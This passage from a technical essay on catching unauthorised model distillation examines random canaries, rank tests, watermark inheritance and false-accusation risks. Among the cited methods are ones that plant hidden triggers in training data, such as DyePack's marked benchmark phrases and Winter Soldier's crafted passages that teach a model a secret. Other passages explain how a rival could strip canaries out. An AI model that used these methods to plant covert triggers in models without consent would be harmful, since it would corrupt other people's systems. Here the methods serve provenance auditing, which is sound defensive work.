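$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{1}{10} = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{n}$$

because the other accounts' names agree with that account's only one time in ten. The table applies the earlier threshold of ten matches to a single account that the company chose in advance.

| Accounts pooled | Match rate with one account's names | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
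| 5 | 28% | 72% |
| 10 | 19% | 22% |
| 100 | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| None (innocent model) | 10% | 0.5% |

With 100 accounts, the names have almost cancelled out, although every answer to the 40 questions carried a canary.

A rival that wants to save money will avoid asking the same question twice, so its accounts will mostly receive different canary prompts. The names then don't cancel out, but each account's canaries are rare. The campaigns that Anthropic described involved 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. If 1% of answers were marked, each account's own canaries would appear in about seven answers, whereas a canary common to all the accounts would appear in 160,000.

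A reasonable compromise is to use one canary for each group of accounts that seem to have the same owner. If the company groups the accounts wrongly, the test loses power, but the limit on false alarms still holds for the claim that the model's behaviour depends on the draw. It is harder to establish who trained on the outputs, because a canary identifies only the accounts that received it, and those may belong to a dataset compiler or to a proxy that sold its logs to several labs. Tracing a canary to accounts also gives a framed developer some protection. If the canary in its model was served only to accounts that nobody can link to the developer, the company has good reason to find out who owned them before it accuses anyone.

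## Drawing canaries at random and ranking them

An accuser can't know how an innocent rival's model would answer, but it does know how it chose its own canary. If it drew the canary at random from a list, every model that had no contact with the draw has the same chance of being falsely accused, whatever its developer trained it on. A 1% chance of a false accusation is then a probability over the accuser's random draw, so the accuser can calculate it without knowing the suspect's training data.

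Zhang and colleagues base a test on this idea. For a company that suspects distillation, it would go as follows:

1. List $N$ alternatives that would fit the same place in an answer, such as the 1,000 numbers from 000 to 999 after "x137 =".
2. Draw one of them, giving each a probability of $1/N$, and record the result.
3. Plant the drawn alternative in the released outputs and leave the others unused.
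4. When a suspect model appears, score all $N$ alternatives on it by the same rule, for instance by the probability that the model gives to each.
5. Flag the model if the planted alternative ranks among the top $k$.

If a company plants one of $N$ numbers, chosen at random, and flags any model that ranks it in the top $k$, the probability of flagging an innocent model is at most $k/N$. With 1,000 numbers and a 1% limit, the company can flag any model that ranks the planted number in the top ten.

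### Why the limit holds for every innocent model

Let $C$ be the planted alternative and $M$ the suspect model. An alternative's rank is the number of alternatives, including itself, that score at least as high as it does. For a particular model $m$, let $T(m)$ be the set of alternatives with rank at most $k$. Every member of this set counts towards the rank of its lowest-scoring member. That rank is at most $k$, so the set has at most $k$ members.

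If the model is innocent, it is independent of the draw, so $C$ is still equally likely to be any of the $N$ alternatives once we know which model we have. Averaging over all the models that the developer might have produced gives

$$P(\text{flag}) = \sum_m P(M=m)\,P(C \in T(m)) = \sum_m P(M=m)\,\frac{|T(m)|}{N} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

This is Lemma 1 in Zhang and colleagues' paper. The probabilities $P(M=m)$ contain everything the accuser doesn't know about the suspect's training, but their values don't matter because they sum to one.

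The lemma shows that an innocent model's preference for a popular number such as 666 doesn't make a false accusation more likely. The model may complete "x137 =" with 666 every time, but a uniform draw has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing 666 as the planted value.

Ties have to count against the accuser, as they do in this definition of rank. Suppose a tester with closed access counts how often an innocent model writes each of ten invented names, and the model never writes any of them. All ten names tie at zero. If the tester ranked every tied name first, the test would flag this model no matter which name the company had planted.

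### The ranking began as a privacy measure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, wanted to know how readily neural networks memorise private data. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and then scored all billion possible nine-digit numbers. The planted number came first, and most of the runners-up were near misses such as 281265117. They called their measure exposure:

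$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

By Lemma 1, an innocent model reaches an exposure of $e$ with probability at most $2^{-e}$. Carlini and colleagues did not need this bound, because they trained the models themselves and were not accusing anyone.

They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary that they planted 10,000 times, in a training run over a billion sequences, reached an exposure of 10, which was too low for them to extract the phrase from the model. But an innocent model would reach that exposure in at most one draw out of 1,024, so a tester with open access could have detected the canary even though the model would practically never write it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of memorisation, still reports exposure, but it measures separately whether the model writes the planted code, because ranking first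 doesn't guarantee that.

Scoring a billion alternatives takes a lot of compute, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated ranks by fitting a smooth curve to a sample of scores. This is reasonable for measuring memorisation, but Lemma 1 doesn't apply to ranks estimated this way. An accuser could instead score a random sample of the unused alternatives and rank the planted one among them. With a sample of 999, the smallest possible p-value is one in a thousand.

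### Twenty prompts with ten names each

Listing a thousand numbers is easy, but finding a thousand names that customers would accept for an algorithm is much harder. With only ten names, a single canary can't bring the limit below 10%. The developer in the earlier example used 20 prompts to get below 10%, and assumed that an innocent model matches the planted name on each prompt with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

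If the developer draws each prompt's planted name separately and uniformly from the list of ten, the binomial distribution used earlier follows from the draws and no longer has to be assumed. However an innocent model answers the 20 prompts, each planted name has a one in ten chance of matching its answer, and the matches are independent because the draws are. The model therefore has a 4.3% chance of five or more matches and a 0.24% chance of seven or more. These chances are lower if it sometimes gives an answer that isn't on the list.

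This also settles the case of the innocent model that matched with probability 0.15 because some planted names were easy to guess. Such a model finds the easy name on every list, but the developer plants that name only a tenth of the time. The model that always gives the same answer to two wordings of a question is harmless too, provided that each wording has its own draw. (Planting two different names for one algorithm might look odd to customers. The developer could use one draw for both wordings, but should then count them as a single prompt.)

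Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, prove the same result for the related problem of detecting models that trained on the questions of a public benchmark. They added odd phrases, such as "(Trust your intuition-select one!)", to a tenth of the questions and drew a random answer option for each phrase. A model that trained on the benchmark should pick the option drawn for a phrase whenever it sees that phrase.

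Cheng and colleagues tested five models using eight phrases with ten options each. Before training on the marked questions, no model gave the drawn option for more than one phrase. After training, all five gave it for at least seven. An innocent model has about a 0.00007% chance of matching at least seven.

The results for a single phrase were much weaker, since two of the five innocent models gave the drawn option. Cheng and colleagues had warned of this. A model that gives the same option whenever it is unsure has a 10% chance of matching a single random draw, and if it does, it will match on every question containing the phrase. Asking more questions with the same phrase doesn't help, because there is still only one draw.

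### An unlucky draw can implicate many models

The limit holds on average over draws, but the accuser makes only one set of draws. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a canary to which half of all innocent models happen to give an unusually good score. A company that draws this canary has a 50% chance of accusing an innocent developer. Lemma 1 still holds, because the company was very unlikely to draw that canary.

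*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) tests a watermark for detecting distillation, in which the company draws a secret key instead of a name. The experiments checked each of 30 innocent models against 100 keys. When the test used the models' raw output scores, it raised 18 false alarms in 3,000 checks, a rate of 0.6%. Key 28 caused all of them, flagging 18 of the 30 models. The innocent models gave nearly identical scores under any given key, so a key that falsely flagged one model was likely to flag others.

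A company that had drawn key 28 would have accused most of the innocent models it tested. The accusations would have seemed to support each other, although they all resulted from the same unlucky draw.

Before drawing a key, a company can test the candidates on models known to be innocent and remove any that produce false positives. Removing two keys out of 100 raises a 1% limit only to about 1.02%, since the draw is uniform over the remaining 98. This won't catch a key that produces false positives only on models the company hasn't seen.

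### What breaks the limit

**The draw must be uniform.** If the company is more likely to pick some alternatives than others, the limit becomes the sum of the $k$ largest probabilities, because an innocent model may favour exactly those alternatives. Suppose an engineer draws one of ten names and redraws until the name sounds plausible. If only five of the names sound plausible, an innocent model that always chooses among those five matches with probability 0.2. Its chance of seven or more matches in 20 prompts rises from 0.24% to 8.7%. The engineer should have deleted the other five names before drawing. Asking a language model to "pick one at random" is also risky, since an innocent suspect may favour the same options.

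Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to treating a newspaper's unpublished drafts as the alternatives to the published article. The newspaper did not choose the final version at random. That version is probably better written than the drafts, so a model may assign it a higher probability even without having trained on it.

**The model must be independent of the draw.** In the Harry Potter example, other people's writing about the books broke this condition. The condition also fails if the company draws its canary after seeing how the suspect model answers. Outsiders will want proof that the draw came first, which a sealed record could provide.

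**The scoring rule must not favour the planted alternative.** An engineer who knows the company planted "Weinberg" might keep rewording the question until a suspect model outputs it. If an innocent model's answers to different wordings are independent, 30 wordings will produce the planted name at least once with probability 96%.

The company can avoid this by keeping the planted name secret from the tester. The tester can then try as many wordings as they like on the suspect, settle on one, and submit the full ranking before anyone reveals the name. The limit still holds, because a tester who doesn't know the planted name can't choose a wording to favour it.

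The context can also favour the planted name. If the teacher's original answer said that the Weinberg transform honours a physicist called Steven, and a tester reuses that passage as a prompt, "Weinberg" will score higher than the nine other names on almost any model. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), which ranks invisible marks in documents, therefore requires the tester to score used and unused marks in the same context. That context must suit all the alternatives equally well.

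**The unused alternatives must stay secret.** A rival that obtains the list can train its model on all ten names equally, so that the planted one no longer stands out. This reduces the test's power but does not by itself endanger innocent developers. They are at risk if a leak separates the planted name from the others. For example, someone might find nine names for an algorithm in a leaked file of unused canaries and warn in a blog post that they are fake. An innocent model that learned from the post would avoid those nine and pick the planted name if a tester asked it to choose among the ten.

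### Using the whole ranking

Counting matches ignores where the planted name ranks when it isn't first. If a suspect model ranks the name second out of ten on most prompts, something has probably affected the model, but its match count may be no higher than chance.

*RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the full ranking to detect models that trained on someone's code. For a chosen variable in each file, a language model proposes a set of replacement names that are about equally plausible. In one example, "task" becomes "thread". The owner publishes the file with a name drawn at random from the set. The tester then ranks all the names in each set by the suspect model's token probabilities and adds up the ranks of the published names across files. For an innocent model, each published name's rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $m$, where $m$ is the number of names in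 the set, so the distribution of the sum is known exactly.

The same method would help with the 20 prompts if the tester has open access. For an innocent model, the ranks of the 20 planted names add up to 110 on average. Flagging a model when the sum is 88 or less gives a false alarm rate of about 4.7%, close to the 4.3% from flagging at five or more matches.

Suppose training has left only a faint trace. The suspect never ranks the planted name in the bottom three places, but is equally likely to rank it in any of the top seven. It then matches on a seventh of prompts, only slightly more often than an innocent model. The match count would flag it 15% of the time, and the rank sum would flag it about 83% of the time.

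Qu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. At a 5% limit on false alarms, they detected over 90% of the marked code collections that their models had trained on, while the best earlier method detected about 54%. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues, which also limits false alarms, makes only two versions of each file and publishes one at random. The tester then counts how often the suspect model prefers the published version. A model that hasn't trained on the files does so half the time on average. With only two versions, each file provides much less information than a rank among many names.

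*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) also uses coin tosses. An auditor includes or omits each of many canaries at random, then guesses from the model's scores which ones were included. A single training run is enough because the many tosses replace the many retrained models that would otherwise be needed.

Variable names look like a promising canary for an AI company, because much of what it sells is code and few customers care what variables are called. The drawback is that customers publish a lot of code, and other developers train on it.

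### Secrets that appear in no text

A rival who suspects that an answer contains a canary can search for it and delete it. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, found a way to teach a model a secret that isn't in its training data. They draw a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one to ten, which together form the secret. They then write training passages that push a model towards it.

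When a model trains on a text, the gradient gives the direction in which its weights move. Bouaziz and colleagues look for passages whose combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the secret's, by maximising the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos\left(\nabla_\theta L(\text{secret}),\ \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(\text{passage}_i)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L$ for its training loss. Tokens can't change gradually, so the method adjusts the probability of every token at each position and samples the passages at the end.

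The test gives the suspect model the secret prompt and checks whether the first token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most probable next tokens. The test then adds that token to the prompt and checks the second, and so on. Each secret token was drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so an innocent model has a 20/49,136 chance of a match on each check, or about 0.04%. Four secrets with five-token responses give 20 checks, and just two matches would have a p-value of about 0.00003.

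The test gave a p-value of about $10^{-55}$ for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, although the crafted passages made up less than 0.005% of its training tokens. The model also retained the secrets after further training on a billion clean tokens. Smaller models learned less. Only 20% of the secret tokens were among the top 20 predictions of a model with 135 million parameters, compared with 100% for the largest model.

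A p-value of $10^{-55}$ effectively rules out luck, but not a leaked secret or a bug in the random number generator, both of which are far more likely than one in $10^{55}$. The limit on false accusations also depends on the suspect using the same tokens as the accuser. When Bouaziz and colleagues trained a model with a different tokeniser, 59% of the secret tokens still appeared in its top 20 predictions, but they could no longer calculate an exact p-value because a uniform draw from one vocabulary isn't uniform in another. The rank test would avoid this problem because it compares the planted response with unused responses drawn in the same way, however the suspect tokenises them.

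A bigger obstacle for an AI company is that the passages are gibberish, which a quality filter can remove and paying customers would notice.

### Training order as the random draw

A random draw can exist even if no one plants a canary, because developers normally shuffle their training data. Models retain a slight trace of the shuffled order.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of order as evidence. It compares the probability that a model gives to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it gives to the same questions in shuffled orders. A model that was not trained on the benchmark should not systematically give the published order a higher probability, provided that order is as good as random. If the benchmark's creators sorted the questions by topic, such a model might still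 give their order a higher probability. Shuffling the questions before publication removes this problem by making the published order a recorded random draw.

With 100 shuffles, this test can't produce a p-value below 1/101, so Oren and colleagues also split the benchmark into 50 pieces and used a t-test to check whether the model, on average, assigned the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders. For one benchmark they had deliberately added to a model's training data, this gave a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. Reaching that value with the original test would have taken about 50 billion shuffles. However, the t-test's limit on false alarms is approximate, and becomes exact only as the sample grows without bound.

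*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a whole training run. Models memorise recent training examples slightly better than early ones. A developer who recorded the shuffled order of the training data can measure the probability a suspect model assigns to each example, and check whether it tends to be higher for later examples. If the suspect is independent of the shuffle, any correlation is due to chance, and the developer can calculate its p-value without knowing anything about the suspect.

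The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a training run has millions of examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models that others had made by further training the open models Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. They also found evidence ($p \approx 10^{-60}$) that one widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of its dataset from the one documented.

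Kuditipudi and colleagues show that comparing models' answers directly, without a random draw, can lead to a false accusation. They applied an existing similarity test to two Pythia models that had been trained separately on nearly the same data. The two agreed on 80% of tokens, whereas one of them agreed on only 77% with a model derived from it. The test would have given a p-value of about 0.00001 even though the two models were independent. Innocent developers train on much the same web pages as everyone else, so their models will often resemble the accuser's, but they have no way of sharing the order of the accuser's training data by accident.

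Closed access weakens the test, but three million prompts with one generated token each still gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for one of OpenAI's smaller models.

For an accusation of distillation, however, the evidence is indirect, because a distilled student is trained only on the teacher's text, whereas these suspects started from the original model's weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues did find traces of training order in generated text, by checking which parts of the training data shared the most phrases with it. But even for text generated directly by the original model, the median p-value was 0.025 with 1.3 million tokens and 0.0003 with 19 million. They did not test whether a student trained on such text inherits the trace.

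## Watermarks keyed to a secret: testing every output

Planted names and phrases can appear in only a small share of a company's answers before customers start to notice. A keyed watermark can cover almost every sentence, because it only affects how the model chooses between words that would all fit. The company makes its random draw once, when it picks the key, and uses that key for all its outputs.

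Some companies already watermark text so that people can recognise it as AI-generated. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu et al., 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic use the SynthID-Text scheme in Gemini and Claude, and that OpenAI has introduced one called textGrain. These watermarks are in effect canaries, whether or not the companies meant to use them to catch distillers.

### Red and green lists

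The easiest keyed watermark to explain is the red-and-green-list scheme, which dates from 2023. The teacher generates each token as follows:

1. Take the last few tokens of the text so far, such as "weather is". These tokens are the window.
2. Put the window and the secret key through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
3. Use that number to pick a random fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as the green list. All other tokens are red.
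4. Add a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token (the raw score that determines its probability), then sample the next token as usual.

With $\delta = 3$, the last step multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 20. If a quarter of tokens are green and the model has no preference between the two colours, it writes a green token 87% of the time instead of 25%. But if it gives a red token a probability of 99.9%, it still writes that token 98% of the time. The watermark is therefore strong where many wordings would do and almost absent where the next token is nearly certain, as in the digits of a sum.

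To check a text, the key holder computes the green list for each window and counts the green tokens. If the writer didn't have the key, about a fraction $\gamma$ of the tokens will be green, because the lists are random. The company therefore doesn't have to estimate this rate from innocent writers, as it would for a habit like asking follow-up questions.

Older watermarks that swap in chosen synonyms lack this advantage, because their tests assume that unmarked text uses each synonym at a fixed rate. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) ran the official code for one of these watermarks on unmarked text. The p-value was 0.76 for ten lines, but 0.0000002 for 500 lines. The assumed rate was slightly wrong, and with more text that small error became statistically significant.

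Another family of keyed watermarks uses the hash to give each candidate token a pseudo-random number $R$ between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest $R^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "glad" has probability 0.6 and $R = 0.5$, while "happy" has probability 0.4 and $R = 0.8$. The results are 0.32 and 0.57, so the teacher writes "happy". Averaged over keys, each token still appears with its original probability. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's version, which alternates at random between two keys so that the same prompt doesn't always get the same answer, and reports that students inherit this watermark too.

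### What a student inherits

In 2023, Gu and colleagues deliberately trained language models to write watermarked text. Sander and colleagues later tested whether a model also picks up a watermark when its developer isn't trying to copy it and only part of the training text carries it. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, using a watermark with a two-token window, $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 3$. They then trained an older model, Llama-1, on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked pairs. The watermark made little difference to Llama-1's benchmark scores.

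The student learns a huge number of small preferences, each tied to one window, without learning the key or the rule. If "nice" is green after "weather is", the teacher writes "weather is nice" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and training raises the student's probability for "nice" in that position, as it would for any common phrase. The green lists of different windows are unrelated, so a preference learned after "weather is" doesn't affect what the student writes after "forecast was".

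A tester therefore has to test the suspect on windows that were in its training data. This is harder with longer windows, because each one occurs less often. In one experiment with fully watermarked training data and closed access, the typical p-value was about $10^{-44}$ for one-token windows, $10^{-10}$ for two-token windows and 0.04 for four-token windows. SynthID-Text and textGrain both use four-token windows, so students may inherit only a weak trace of the watermarks that companies deploy.

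With open access, Sander and colleagues use what they call reading mode. The tester feeds the teacher's watermarked text through the suspect and checks at every position whether the suspect's most probable next token is green, so the suspect doesn't need to generate any text. With closed access, the tester prompts the suspect with instructions generated by the teacher and scores only the answer tokens whose windows are common in the teacher's watermarked text.

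Having the exact text that the suspect trained on helps in both cases, but fresh text from the same teacher can be enough. With open access and fresh text, the p-value was below $10^{-5}$ when 5% of the training data carried the watermark.

### A false alarm that came from the prompts

The test compares the number of green tokens with a binomial distribution, which assumes that each scored token is an independent draw with probability $\gamma$ of being green. Sander and colleagues use two de-duplication rules to make this assumption hold.

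The first is to count each combination of window and next token only once. If an innocent model writes "weather is nice" 500 times and "nice" happens to be green, counting all 500 would make one coincidence look like strong evidence. Testers of ordinary watermarked text already followed this rule.

The second rule, which is specific to testing models, is that a token doesn't count if its window has already appeared in the text given to the suspect model. That text is the prompt under closed access and everything earlier in the passage under open access.

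To see whether the second rule matters, they ran the test on a model trained only on unmarked text. A sound test would give p-values averaging 0.5. Both columns of the table apply the first rule.

| Access to the innocent model | Average p-value without the second rule | Average p-value with it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.053 | 0.46 |
| Closed | below $10^{-30}$ | 0.42 |

Without the second rule, the closed-access test produced overwhelming evidence against an innocent model. No significance level used in practice would have protected its developer, because the level would have had to be as low as $10^{-30}$.

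The green tokens came from the test prompts. The teacher had written these prompts with the watermark, and the innocent model repeated parts of them in its answers. Sander and colleagues give the extreme example of a prompt that asks the model to repeat a watermarked sentence, so that the tester finds the company's watermark in the reply.

Ordinary answers quote much less than this, but a little copying is enough to produce a very small p-value. With a million scored tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary green, a green share of only about 25.5% gives a p-value of $10^{-30}$.

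Reading mode has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the watermarked passage contains "The weather is nice. The weather is nice." When the suspect reaches the second "weather is", it will predict "nice" because the phrase is already in its context, so it could make that prediction without any training on the teacher's text. At the first "weather is", the suspect has nothing to copy, so its prediction is fair evidence.

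The argument that a random draw protects every innocent model has a gap. An innocent model is independent of the key, but its answers also depend on the prompts, which the company wrote using the key. For example, a prompt that describes a physicist called Steven favours the planted name "Weinberg", although a human reader could spot that problem.

Another fix is to use prompts without the watermark, as Sander and colleagues did in some of their closed-access tests. The suspect model then can't copy the watermark from the prompt, but the tester gives up prompts that might have revealed more of the trace.

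The second rule is also not enough for some watermarks. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports a check of the reading test, apparently on a model with no training on the marked text. Two versions of the red-and-green-list scheme gave harmless p-values of 0.93 and 0.76, but WaterMax, which generates several candidate texts and keeps the one with the strongest watermark, gave 0.000001. I suspect this selection causes the low p-value, because it favours passages whose most predictable next words happen to be green, and a model that never trained on the marked text will predict those words too.

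For red-and-green lists, Sander and colleagues prove that the two rules give the binomial distribution if the hash function behaves ideally. Their averages of 0.46 and 0.42 are a little below 0.5. With so few runs, this could easily be chance, but Sander and colleagues suspect a small remaining dependence between windows that share tokens. The check used only one innocent model throughout, with three keys for the closed-access version.

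### Antidistillation fingerprinting

The red-and-green-list scheme favours all green tokens equally, including many that a student would almost never write. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) instead concentrates the bias on tokens that a student is likely to learn from.

The company doesn't know which model a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. The proxy reads the same text as the teacher and gives each possible next token $t$ a probability $q_t$. If $S$ is the green list, the proxy's total probability of writing a green token is $L = \sum_{t \in S} q_t$. The company then adds $\lambda\Delta_t$ to the teacher's score for each token, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and

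$$\Delta_t = q_t\left(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\right)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one.

Suppose the proxy gives "therefore" a probability of 0.5, "so" 0.3, "hence" 0.1 and "thus" 0.1, and that "therefore" and "hence" are green. Then $L$ is 0.6, and the values of $\Delta$ are +0.20, −0.18, +0.04 and −0.06, in that order. $\Delta$ is five times as large for "therefore" as for "hence", and it is zero for a green token to which the proxy gives zero probability.

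The formula approximates how much the proxy's probability of writing a green token would rise if it took one training step on this token. Calculating this exactly would require a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a training step on one token's score doesn't change the other tokens' scores, and that all scores are equally easy to change. They prove that this holds if only the proxy's last layer can change, but it is a rough approximation for a real student, whose layers all change. An error in the approximation reduces the test's power but doesn't cause false accusations, because the proxy isn't used to calculate the p-value.

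The formula also does less damage where the teacher is nearly certain. Suppose the teacher and proxy are both 99% sure of a digit, which is red, and the remaining 1% is on a single green token. At a sampling temperature of 1, the older scheme with $\delta = 6$ would make the teacher write the wrong digit 80% of the time, compared with 14% for the new one with $\lambda = 140$. In the experiments, these two settings reduced the teacher's overall accuracy by about the same amount. In the "therefore" example, by contrast, $\lambda = 140$ makes "therefore" practically certain.

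### From green tokens to a p-value

The company tests the suspect on $n$ contexts, which are unfinished passages, no two ending in the same window. With open access, it records the suspect's probability of continuing each context with a green token. With closed access, it samples one token per context and records 1 if the token is green and 0 otherwise. Let $g$ be the average of the $n$ recorded values.

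The null hypothesis is that the suspect's generation is independent of the key. If so, each context contributes a number between 0 and 1 with expected value $\gamma$, and Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average is likely to stray, to obtain

$$p = \exp\left(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\right)$$

for any $g$ above $\gamma$. With 10,000 contexts and half the vocabulary green, a suspect with a green average of 52% has a p-value of $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. At 50.5% the p-value is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.6, which is no evidence at all. A suspect that stayed at 50.5% would need about 92,000 contexts to reach a p-value of 1%.

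The formula is conservative, which costs the test some statistical power. With closed access, the exact binomial calculation gives p-values of about 0.00003 for the first suspect and 0.16 for the second. The formula would give an innocent model that satisfied all the assumptions a p-value below 1% only about 0.12% of the time.

### How well it detects students

In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 7,473 school maths problems, and 3-billion-parameter student models trained on its solutions. To measure error rates, Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on watermarked solutions for each method and another 100 on unmarked solutions from the same teacher.

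In the most realistic setting, the company has closed access, doesn't have the student's training data, and has used a proxy from a different model family. There the new method detected 55% of the students and the older watermark 24%, with no false alarms among the 100 unmarked students. These figures use the threshold that best separated the two groups without flagging any unmarked student, rather than a false alarm level fixed in advance, such as 1%. A company could find that threshold only if it already knew which students were innocent. A hundred runs are also too few to establish a very low false alarm rate.

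The cost to the teacher was heavy. The table gives its accuracy on the maths problems at different strengths.

| Teacher's accuracy | Older watermark ($\delta$) | New method ($\lambda$) |
|---|---|---|
| about 80% | 5 | 64 |
| 66–67% | 6 | 140 |
| 47–52% | 7 | 256 |
| about 40% | 7.5 | 384 |

The detection rates of 55% and 24% come from the second row, where the teacher got about 13 more problems wrong in every hundred, even compared with the weaker watermark in the first row. I doubt any company would accept this for paying customers to catch about half of its distillers. Xu and colleagues expect companies to watermark only the answers to requests that already look like distillation, so only customers under suspicion would get worse answers. The loss of quality should also be smaller for conversation than for maths, since the wording can vary more.

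### Do the test contexts give the key away?

The proof of the p-value formula has the same weak point as the test with watermarked prompts. It goes from "the suspect is independent of the key" to "the suspect's next token after each context is independent of that context's green list". This step is valid if the contexts are independent of the key.

The contexts in these experiments very likely contained watermarked text. They came from the watermarked training text in one version of the test, and in the more realistic version from new answers by the teacher to the same prompts, apparently with the watermark on. Xu and colleagues remove contexts that end in the same two tokens, which is a stricter form of the first de-duplication rule. They don't mention the second rule, and their proof doesn't cover copying.

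These texts contain a lot of repetition because the teacher solves each problem twice, first in its reasoning and then in its written answer. In one published example, it states in both places that Natalia sold 48 clips in April. An innocent model given the first solution can easily predict much of the second, including the green tokens.

Whether the limit on false accusations holds depends on which context the program keeps when several end in the same window. The paper doesn't specify this. If the program always keeps the first, the window won't have appeared earlier in that text, so the second rule holds automatically. Later contexts still contain tokens influenced by earlier green lists, so the scores aren't strictly independent. But each score has expected value $\gamma$ given everything before it, and Hoeffding's bound also covers that case if the tester fixes $n$ in advance. If the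 program instead keeps the last context or a random one, many of the remaining contexts will contain an earlier copy of their own window.

A small leak would be hard to notice in a small test. Suppose an innocent model copies a token from earlier in the text in 1% of contexts, and the watermark has made 85% of those tokens green instead of 50%. The model's average share of green tokens rises from 50% to 50.35%. The table shows how often a closed-access test at the 1% level would flag the model.

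| Contexts | Green average needed for a flag | Innocent model flagged without copying | Innocent model flagged with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51.5% | 0.12% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 50.5% | 0.12% | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.15% | 0.12% | almost always |

With 10,000 contexts, the formula's margin is large enough to offset the leak, and the false alarm rate is still about 1%. With a million contexts, the company would accuse almost every innocent developer it tested.

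Xu and colleagues compared the formula with their 100 unmarked students, and the share with p-values below any given threshold never exceeded that threshold. This makes a large leak unlikely in their experiments, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The formula is proven to limit false alarms only if the contexts can't reveal their own green lists. For the contexts they used, the evidence that it does so comes from trials, as do the detection rates. An accuser could easily make the proof apply by discarding any context whose final window appears earlier in the text.

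### One key for every innocent model

Even with clean contexts, the p-value is a probability over random draws of the key. Innocent models tend to predict the same next word in the same context, so a key that makes those words green raises all their scores together. The unlucky key that flagged 18 of 30 innocent models had this problem.

The 100 unmarked students provide limited evidence about false alarms. Xu and colleagues write that both methods used the same key, and they don't report drawing a new one for each run. If all 100 runs used one key, the absence of false alarms is evidence about that key, but only weak evidence about the next one a company might draw. The students were also similar, since they all started from the same base model and trained on one teacher's solutions.

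Dao and colleagues measured how much the false-alarm rate varies between keys in ordinary text detection. They drew 1,000 keys for each watermark and ran each key on 10,000 unmarked passages per dataset, with a target of 1% false alarms. The red-and-green-list scheme stayed below 1% on average, but on web text and code about one key in ten had a rate above 1.5%. The green lists of these bad keys happen to contain common word pairs, so ordinary writing looks watermarked. Four-token windows helped with web text, but some bad keys remained for code, which is more repetitive.

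Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) found something similar when testing models in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*. One of the two keys in their larger experiments gave high scores even to models that had never trained on watermarked text. This happened when they continued training an existing model, but hardly at all when they trained one from scratch. They suspect that some keys match tendencies the existing model already has.

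Their preliminary experiments also suggested that the standard formulas can give wrong p-values even after careful de-duplication. They replaced these formulas with the same rank test as for planted names, ranking the real key among up to a million random keys that the company never used. This test needs no assumption about how green tokens depend on one another, because any dependence affects the unused keys too.

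Ranking doesn't solve the copying problem. Tokens that an innocent model copies from a watermarked passage are unusually green under the real key and no other, so the real key would still rank near the top. Ranking also doesn't protect against an unlucky draw of the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that false positives for a single key could exceed the nominal rate, and suggest looking for "quiet" keys that produce few false positives on innocent models.

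Dao and colleagues offer a stricter threshold that needs no innocent models. To limit false alarms to $\alpha$, the tester flags only p-values below $\alpha^2/4$. The false alarm rate averaged over all keys is then at most $\alpha^2/4$, so at most a fraction $\alpha/2$ of keys can have a rate above $\alpha/2$, because a larger fraction would push the average over its limit. The chance of drawing one of these keys, plus the chance of a false alarm with any other key, is at most $\alpha$.

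In their text experiments, this threshold removed every bad key, and the red-and-green-list scheme still detected 99.3% of watermarked passages, down from 99.8%. The argument also applies to a population of innocent models, provided that the original p-value is valid on average. But a watermark is far fainter in a student than in the teacher's own text, so the loss of power could be much larger. For a 1% limit, the p-value has to be below 0.000025. With 10,000 contexts, Xu and colleagues' formula then requires a green average of 52.3%, so the suspect at 52% would not be flagged.

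## Thresholds set from control prompts or innocent models

Many proposed tests for unauthorised training involve no random draw, in some cases because the accuser released the text before thinking of planting a canary. The accuser must then estimate how an innocent model would score, usually by giving the suspect model other prompts or by giving the same prompts to other models. These comparisons can produce very small p-values, but the p-values limit false accusations only if the comparison is fair.

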